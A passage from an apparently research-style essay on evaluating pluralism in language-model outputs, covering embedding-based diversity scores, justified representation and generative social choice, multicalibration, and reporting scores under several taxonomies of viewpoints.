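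Switching between embeddings that aim to capture meaning often leaves the same method in first place. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recomputed the Vendi Score with five embedding models, and the same method of generating ideas came first each time. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) ranked five methods by the novelty of their output, once with an LLM judge and once with embeddings. The rankings had a correlation of 0.83, so fewer than one pair of methods in ten changed places on average. Agreement was weaker for individual outputs, so a measure that is good enough for comparing methods can still be unreliable for judging a single output.

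These measures are not always stable, though. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), which tested 21 diversity measures, warns that two embedding models designed to capture the same property can produce different rankings. Results can also depend on how an evaluator turns similarities into a score. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used two embedding-based measures of idea diversity. People scored highest on one, but a model that used personas and step-by-step reasoning scored higher than people on the other.

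Yang and colleagues varied both the embedding model and the radius. The table shows the models' coverage as a share of human coverage.

| Setting | Uses for a rope | Ten unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting (MPNet embedding, median radius) | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.527 |
| MiniLM embedding | 0.394 | 0.417 | 0.590 |
| BGE-M3 embedding | 0.336 | 0.499 | 0.584 |
| Smaller radius (25th percentile) | 0.205 | 0.273 | 0.355 |
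| Larger radius (90th percentile) | 0.758 | 0.819 | 0.822 |

People had higher coverage than models in every row, regardless of the settings, but the size of the gap depended far more on the radius than on the embedding model. Models covered a fifth as many uses for a rope as people did with the small radius, and three quarters as many with the large one. The radius plays the same role as granularity in a list of categories. These figures are averages over all the models, so they don't show whether the models' ranking would also stay the same if the radius changed.

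Agreement between embedding models can also be misleading, because they may all miss the same thing. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four embedding models and found that, with all of them, distances between texts were a poor guide to whether two solutions to a maths problem used different approaches. A second formula is an even weaker check if it uses the same similarities. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the Vendi Score and the average distance between outputs should be expected to agree when both are calculated from one embedding.

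### Checking a distance against human judgements

Supporters of similarity-based measures can reply that a distance, unlike many category lists, is easy to test. An evaluator can ask people how similar two texts are and compare their answers with the computed distance. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) asked people to judge the diversity of sets of research proposals, and the Vendi Score agreed with the majority 87 percent of the time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar 90 pairs of responses were overall, in meaning and in form. These separate ratings can show which kind of similarity a measure captures.

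Yang and colleagues had two human annotators and two LLMs judge 600 pairs of texts. For uses of a rope, the judges saw clear similarity in 77 percent of the pairs that the method counted as covered and 23 percent of the uncovered pairs. For fan fiction, they saw clearly similar events in only 32 percent of the covered pairs and 11 percent of the uncovered pairs. The distance was therefore a good guide to similarity between short ideas but a poor guide to similarity between plots. The four judges agreed only moderately with one another, so human judgement is not a fixed standard.

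Researchers can also test a distance measure by how well it predicts an outcome. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculated the Vendi Score for about 500,000 groups of models using two kinds of similarity, one based on the meaning of the models' answers and the other on an estimate of how the models produce them. Groups with higher scores gave fewer wrong majority answers, and scores based on the second kind of similarity predicted this better. This is a reason to prefer the second kind for predicting these errors, although it might be no better for measuring pluralism.

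Leinster and Cobbold accept that no single measure of similarity is correct. In their view diversity is subjective, and if one community is more diverse genetically and another functionally, "that is not a contradiction but a point of interest". This is a good defence when the evaluator says which kind of similarity the score uses, but a weaker one when a company can choose whichever distance makes its model look best. Berriaud and colleagues make a similar point about news feeds, where the distance affects who gets seen. They say the distance should be transparent and agreed upon.

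For pluralism, the most relevant test of whether two texts are similar is whether people who hold the view in one would accept the other as a statement of their own view. General similarity ratings do not measure this, since a reader could reasonably rate "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" as similar. The votes that Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected come closer to measuring it, because participants said whether they agreed with one another's opinions. An evaluator could use such votes to calculate how often people who accept one statement reject another, and then check whether the embedding places the two far apart.

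## Checking a result across many groupings

An evaluator who keeps groups rather than replacing them with distances can still avoid relying on a single list of groups. One way is to check every group of people that is large enough and agrees on something.

### Every large group that agrees

Voting theorists have a practical way to check every such group. They study elections in which each voter can approve several candidates for a committee. The simplest rule elects the candidates with the most approvals, which can leave a large minority with no seats. This happens when 51 percent of voters approve one set of candidates, enough to fill every seat, and the other 49 percent approve different ones.

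Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) proposed a minimum standard in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. With n voters and k seats, a committee fails to provide justified representation if there is a group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate, but none of them approves anyone on the committee.

Statements can take the place of candidates. Suppose 12 people vote on five statements and an evaluator has to choose three of them.

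| Statement (invented example) | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Check the background of every gun buyer | Persons 1–7 |
| Ban assault weapons | Persons 1–7 |
| Raise the minimum age for buying a gun | Persons 1–7 |
| Keep existing laws | Persons 8–11 |
| Repeal most gun laws | Person 12 |

The three most popular statements represent the same seven people. Persons 8 to 11 agree on "keep existing laws" and approve none of the three. With 12 people and three statements, a group needs four members to have a claim. These four have one, so the slate fails. Replacing any of the three statements with "keep existing laws" makes it pass, since person 12 alone has no claim.

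Nobody had to decide whether the first three statements are one viewpoint or three. Adding an exact clone of a statement, approved by the same people, also can't make a passing slate fail, because any group that could object by pointing to the clone could already have objected by pointing to the original.

Splitting one view into views that really differ can change the result. Suppose the evaluator replaces "keep existing laws" with one statement about self-defence and another about distrust of government, and two of the four people approve each. No four people outside the majority now agree on any statement, so the slate that failed before now passes.

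Aziz and colleagues prove that some slate always passes. An evaluator can find one by repeatedly adding the statement approved by the largest number of people who are still unrepresented. But the standard is weak, because a whole group counts as represented once one member approves a statement on the slate. Some stricter versions cannot be met for certain sets of votes. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) reports a similar limit for summarising many people's rankings in a few. One guarantee does not hold in general, but it can hold if preferences have a simple structure, such as everyone favouring the options nearest their own position on a line.

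This standard could distinguish between two models that tie on coverage. On OvertonBench's climate question, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 each covered one of four clusters, but o4-mini's cluster contained 49 of the 61 participants and R1's contained three. Suppose that only people in the covered cluster feel represented, that everyone approves only their own cluster's statements, and that an answer has room for k positions. The largest group o4-mini leaves out has eight people, who have a claim only if k is at least 8, while the largest group R1 leaves out has 49 people, who have a claim if k is at least 2.

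### Generative social choice

A group can object only if the evaluator's list includes a statement that its members would agree on. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction by considering every statement someone could write, and used a language model to search for good ones.

They also strengthened the standard to balanced justified representation, which matches each person to one statement and each statement to an equal number of people. A slate fails if some group of n/k people would all rate the same other statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their own matched statements below it.

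Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, show why the balance matters. If nine people hold a view and one holds the opposite view, a slate with one statement for each view can satisfy the ordinary standard, but the balanced version gives nine tenths of the space to the majority. The balanced version is therefore closer to distributional pluralism, and the ordinary version to Overton pluralism.

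The process that Fish and colleagues designed works as follows:

1. A language model writes a statement that n/k of the people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. A language model predicts how each person would rate it.
3. The n/k people with the highest predicted ratings are matched to the statement and leave the pool.
4. The process repeats with the remaining people until there are k statements.

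Fish and colleagues prove that the slate meets the balanced standard if the model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly. GPT-4o did neither. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, although it correctly ordered 87 percent of pairs with different true ratings. It was also poor at finding people who might agree, so the researchers used clustering for that step. They used the clusters only to generate candidate statements, and people outside a cluster can still be matched to its statement.

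In a trial on abortion policy, 100 US residents described their views, and the process produced five statements. Another 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 of these raters to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one rated it below "well". Five statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt scored almost as high, with 78 people choosing one of the top two ratings and three choosing a rating below "well".

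Fish and colleagues also looked for groups that could object to either slate by pointing to a statement on the other. A group needed 20 people for its objection to count. The largest group objecting to their slate had five people, who preferred a statement that would criminalise abortion in all cases. The largest group objecting to GPT-4o's slate had nine. This is encouraging, but they tested only five alternatives to each slate, and the guarantee is supposed to cover every possible statement.

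The five people who wanted abortion criminalised also show a drawback of the threshold. They are too few to be guaranteed a statement on a slate of five, however strongly they feel. The size of the slate, like the number of positions in maximum equal approval, has much the same effect as the granularity of a list of categories.

### Audits of slates and summaries

Boehmer and colleagues replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. With 80 people and 160 words, a group of five can claim a 10-word statement and a group of 20 a 40-word one. Small groups can get a short statement instead of nothing, although the word limit still sets a minimum group size.

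The tests used three sets of drug reviews and a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Between 5 and 19 percent of the alternative statements sampled had enough support to violate the standard, compared with 13 to 68 percent for four simpler methods. GPT-4o predicted all the ratings, so these figures don't show whether the reviewers and residents would have felt represented.

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, audited 12 sessions in which participants proposed questions for a panel of experts. For each slate of questions, they divided the size of the largest group with a shared objection by n/k. A slate fails if the result is 1 or more.

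| How the questions were chosen | Sessions with a value of 1 or more | Range of values |
|---|---|---|
| By moderators | 6 of 12 | 0.74–2.23 |
| At random (average) | 12 of 12 | 1.08–1.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o (average) | 3 of 12 | 0.55–1.05 |
| Best of 100 GPT-4o slates | 0 of 12 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Best selection of participants' questions | 0 of 12 | 0.24–0.53 |

The moderators' worst result came from a forum on chatbots that had 293 participants and 11 questions. About 60 people shared an objection, when 27 would have been enough. GPT-4o's average slate was more representative than the moderators' in ten sessions and less representative in two.

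De and colleagues assumed that people like questions similar to their own, rather than asking participants which questions they preferred. They measured similarity with text-embedding-3-small, the model that separated opposite claims poorly in the classroom tool. The slates in the bottom two rows also have an advantage, because the researchers chose them using the same measure that scored them. But slates optimised with one embedding model also scored well with two others.

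Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared ways of selecting opinions from online discussions about protests in the United States. On controversial questions, choosing the most approved opinions represented people no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Methods based on justified representation did best when only two or three opinions could be chosen. These methods also need no political labels, unlike those that select opinions approved across party lines, but Hafid and colleagues warn that they can leave out new, unpopular opinions.

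Language models may have a similar weakness when they summarise opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined summaries of 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model's summaries were worse at representing people who considered their own opinion a minority view than at representing everyone else. Researchers have also started to apply guarantees to single answers, and *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) does so when a model responds instead of during training.

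All these guarantees depend on knowing what people approve of. One question that Hafid and colleagues studied had 307 participants and 306 opinions, so there were about 94,000 possible votes. Each person voted on only a few opinions, and a statistical model predicted the rest. An audit can therefore miss a group if the model predicts its members' votes badly.

### Checking many overlapping subgroups

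Justified representation identifies groups by their votes, but an evaluator may also want to check demographic groups and their combinations. Suppose an answer satisfies 90 percent of Democratic women and of Republican men, but only 10 percent of Democratic men and of Republican women. If the four groups are the same size, the answer satisfies 50 percent of women, men, Democrats and Republicans alike. Grouping people only by party or only by gender would therefore hide the problem. In 2018 Michael Kearns and three colleagues called this kind of pattern "fairness gerrymandering".

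Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues introduced the same year, is a standard for predictions about many overlapping groups. Suppose an LLM judge predicts how well people will feel represented by an answer. The judge is multicalibrated if, for every group S on a long list and every predicted rating v:

|average actual rating − v| ≤ ε, among members of S whose predicted rating is v

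Here ε is the largest error the evaluator tolerates. If the judge predicts a rating of 4 for some older Republican women, their actual ratings must average within ε of 4. An algorithm achieves this by finding a group and a predicted rating where the average error exceeds ε, correcting those predictions, and repeating until it finds no more. In practice, the standard usually doesn't apply to combinations of group and predicted rating that contain very few people.

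If the judge is multicalibrated, the evaluator can divide people into any of the listed groups without the judge's average for any of them being heavily biased. But multicalibration doesn't make the model's answers more pluralistic. A perfectly multicalibrated judge can correctly predict that a model represents older people badly. The evaluator also has to decide which attributes to record, and can't check groups defined by opinion unless someone collects opinions.

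The number of people needed per group grows slowly as more groups are checked. With five attributes that each have four values, and the option of leaving any attribute open, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible groups. Under a standard bound, about 185 people from one group are enough to estimate, within 10 percentage points and with 95 percent confidence, the share of that group who feel represented. About 590 people per group are enough for all 3,125 estimates to be that accurate at once.

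Small groups are the main reason this check needs so much data. If the smallest group an evaluator wants to check is 5 percent of the population, a random sample needs about 11,700 people, and OvertonBench has about 60 per question. Many of the 3,125 combinations would each make up much less than 5 percent. Multicalibration needs still more data, because it checks each predicted rating separately.

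### Reporting the score under several taxonomies

Social scientists use multiverse analysis to test whether a finding depends on how they analysed the data. They rerun the analysis under every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. A specification curve plots these results from lowest to highest, above a grid that shows which choices produced each one. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) used 960 combinations to re-examine a study that classified texts. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) drew curves for ten published papers and marked the three choices that most often overturned each result.

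To check a pluralism score, the evaluator would keep the questions, the answers and the measure fixed and vary only the taxonomy. The table shows average coverage for three models in an invented example.

| Taxonomy (invented scores) | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sides | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | A, B, C |
| Four positions | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | A, B, C |
| Clusters of at least three people | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.40 | B, A, C |
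| All clusters, including single people | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 | B, C, A |
| Range | 0.40–0.90 | 0.48–0.80 | 0.40–0.65 | |

The ranking A, B, C holds under two of the four taxonomies. Comparing the models in pairs is more informative. A beats B under two taxonomies and C under three, while B beats C under all four. B's lead over C is the most reliable result in the table, but the ranges alone would not show it because they overlap.

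The list of taxonomies can also contain clones. If the evaluator added three clusterings almost identical to the last one, A would beat B under two of seven taxonomies instead of two of four, although nobody had learned anything new. Clone-robust weights could reduce this effect. Adding duplicates of existing taxonomies doesn't affect whether a result is unanimous, as B's lead over C is.

The evaluator should choose the taxonomies before seeing the scores, since it would otherwise be easy to leave out one that weakens the result. Scores that measure something different, such as prevalence-weighted coverage or coverage of moral foundations, belong in a separate table.

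No pluralism benchmark appears to have published its model ranking under a full set of taxonomies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran 270 clusterings per question, so they could have reported how often each model kept its rank. Evaluators in other areas have done similar checks. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested how consistently language models identify the structure of a prompt, then redrew its sample of prompts 10,000 times. The last-placed model stayed last in 99 percent of the usable samples, but each of the four models in the middle kept its exact rank in only 27 to 48 percent.

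That test varied the sample of prompts, and the results also changed when the evaluators handled repeated measurements differently. A pluralism evaluation would need to resample people and questions as well as change the taxonomy. If resampling often makes A and B swap places within a single taxonomy, a swap between two taxonomies may be due to chance.

### Who should choose the taxonomies

Even a multiverse analysis needs someone to decide which taxonomies are defensible. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's COMAL framework, which she presents in *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, separates five parts of such a decision. For a pluralism score, they could be:

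- **Criteria:** whether the score counts positions, reasons or values
- **Origin:** whose views it uses
- **Measurement:** whether those views come from votes, ratings or written opinions
- **Aggregation:** whether each view counts equally or by prevalence
- **Legitimacy:** who had the authority to make the other four choices, and by what process

Three options for each of the first four parts would already give 81 versions of pluralism. Kasirzadeh argues that the space of possible pluralistic values is much larger than people usually recognise, and that projects that claim to be pluralistic can therefore lack democratic legitimacy. For example, a developer could consult thousands of people about their values but decide alone how to sort and weigh the answers. In a 2024 talk, she said that such choices often rest on developers' implicit assumptions about what is legitimate.

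In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial pluralism hides an approach that serves one set of values. She argues that no single way of implementing pluralism is correct, and proposes "value cards" to document the choices behind a system.

One option is to let participants choose the categories, because they know whether a category describes their view or merges it with one they reject. Mayer (2025) argues in *Infrastructuring Contestability* that when values are defined from the top down, users and communities have no real way to challenge them. Mushkani would give affected people authority over how evaluators frame the problem, weigh evidence and revise the categories, as well as a right to appeal.

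The main objection is that participants can be unfair to one another. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have historically endorsed discriminatory norms. For instance, a majority of participants could leave a religious minority's view off the list. Someone also has to decide who gets to participate.

Developers can apply one set of rules across many topics and update it quickly, and others can criticise the rules if they are published. The same paper argues that explicit principles can be easier to contest than values a model absorbs from human ratings, which reflect "whichever preferences annotation budgets happened to sample". But developers have a conflict of interest. In the invented table, the company behind Model A would benefit most from reporting the scores based on two sides, and the company behind Model B from reporting those based on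 clusters.

An independent evaluator avoids that conflict but still has to choose its criteria. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote the eight criteria in its *Pluralism Evaluation Framework*, which include cultural sensitivity and engagement with several perspectives. The organisation plans to ask people from varied backgrounds to check its scoring rules and may reject rules that fail. It also plans to keep some scenarios and rules private so that developers can't tune their models to the test, though this would make the results harder for outsiders to check.

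Public bodies can claim a mandate that companies and volunteers lack. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that democratic processes can make decisions about AI legitimate because they show that people have actively endorsed those decisions. He considers this especially important for technologies that operate nationally or internationally. But the politicians who run a public body have a stake in how it draws political categories, and no single government represents all the users of a chatbot used in many countries.

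A vote cannot fully settle which taxonomy to use either. Gabriel notes that methods for combining people's preferences seem unable to determine whose preferences count, how to measure them or how to combine them. Someone would have to choose the voters and the candidate taxonomies before the vote could start.

Instead, participants, developers and public bodies could each submit a taxonomy, and an independent evaluator could score the same saved answers under all of them. If B beat C under every taxonomy, nobody would need to agree on which taxonomy was best. If A and B ranked differently under different taxonomies, the evaluator could publish the questions that caused the difference, and people could argue about whether the views A missed deserved their own categories.
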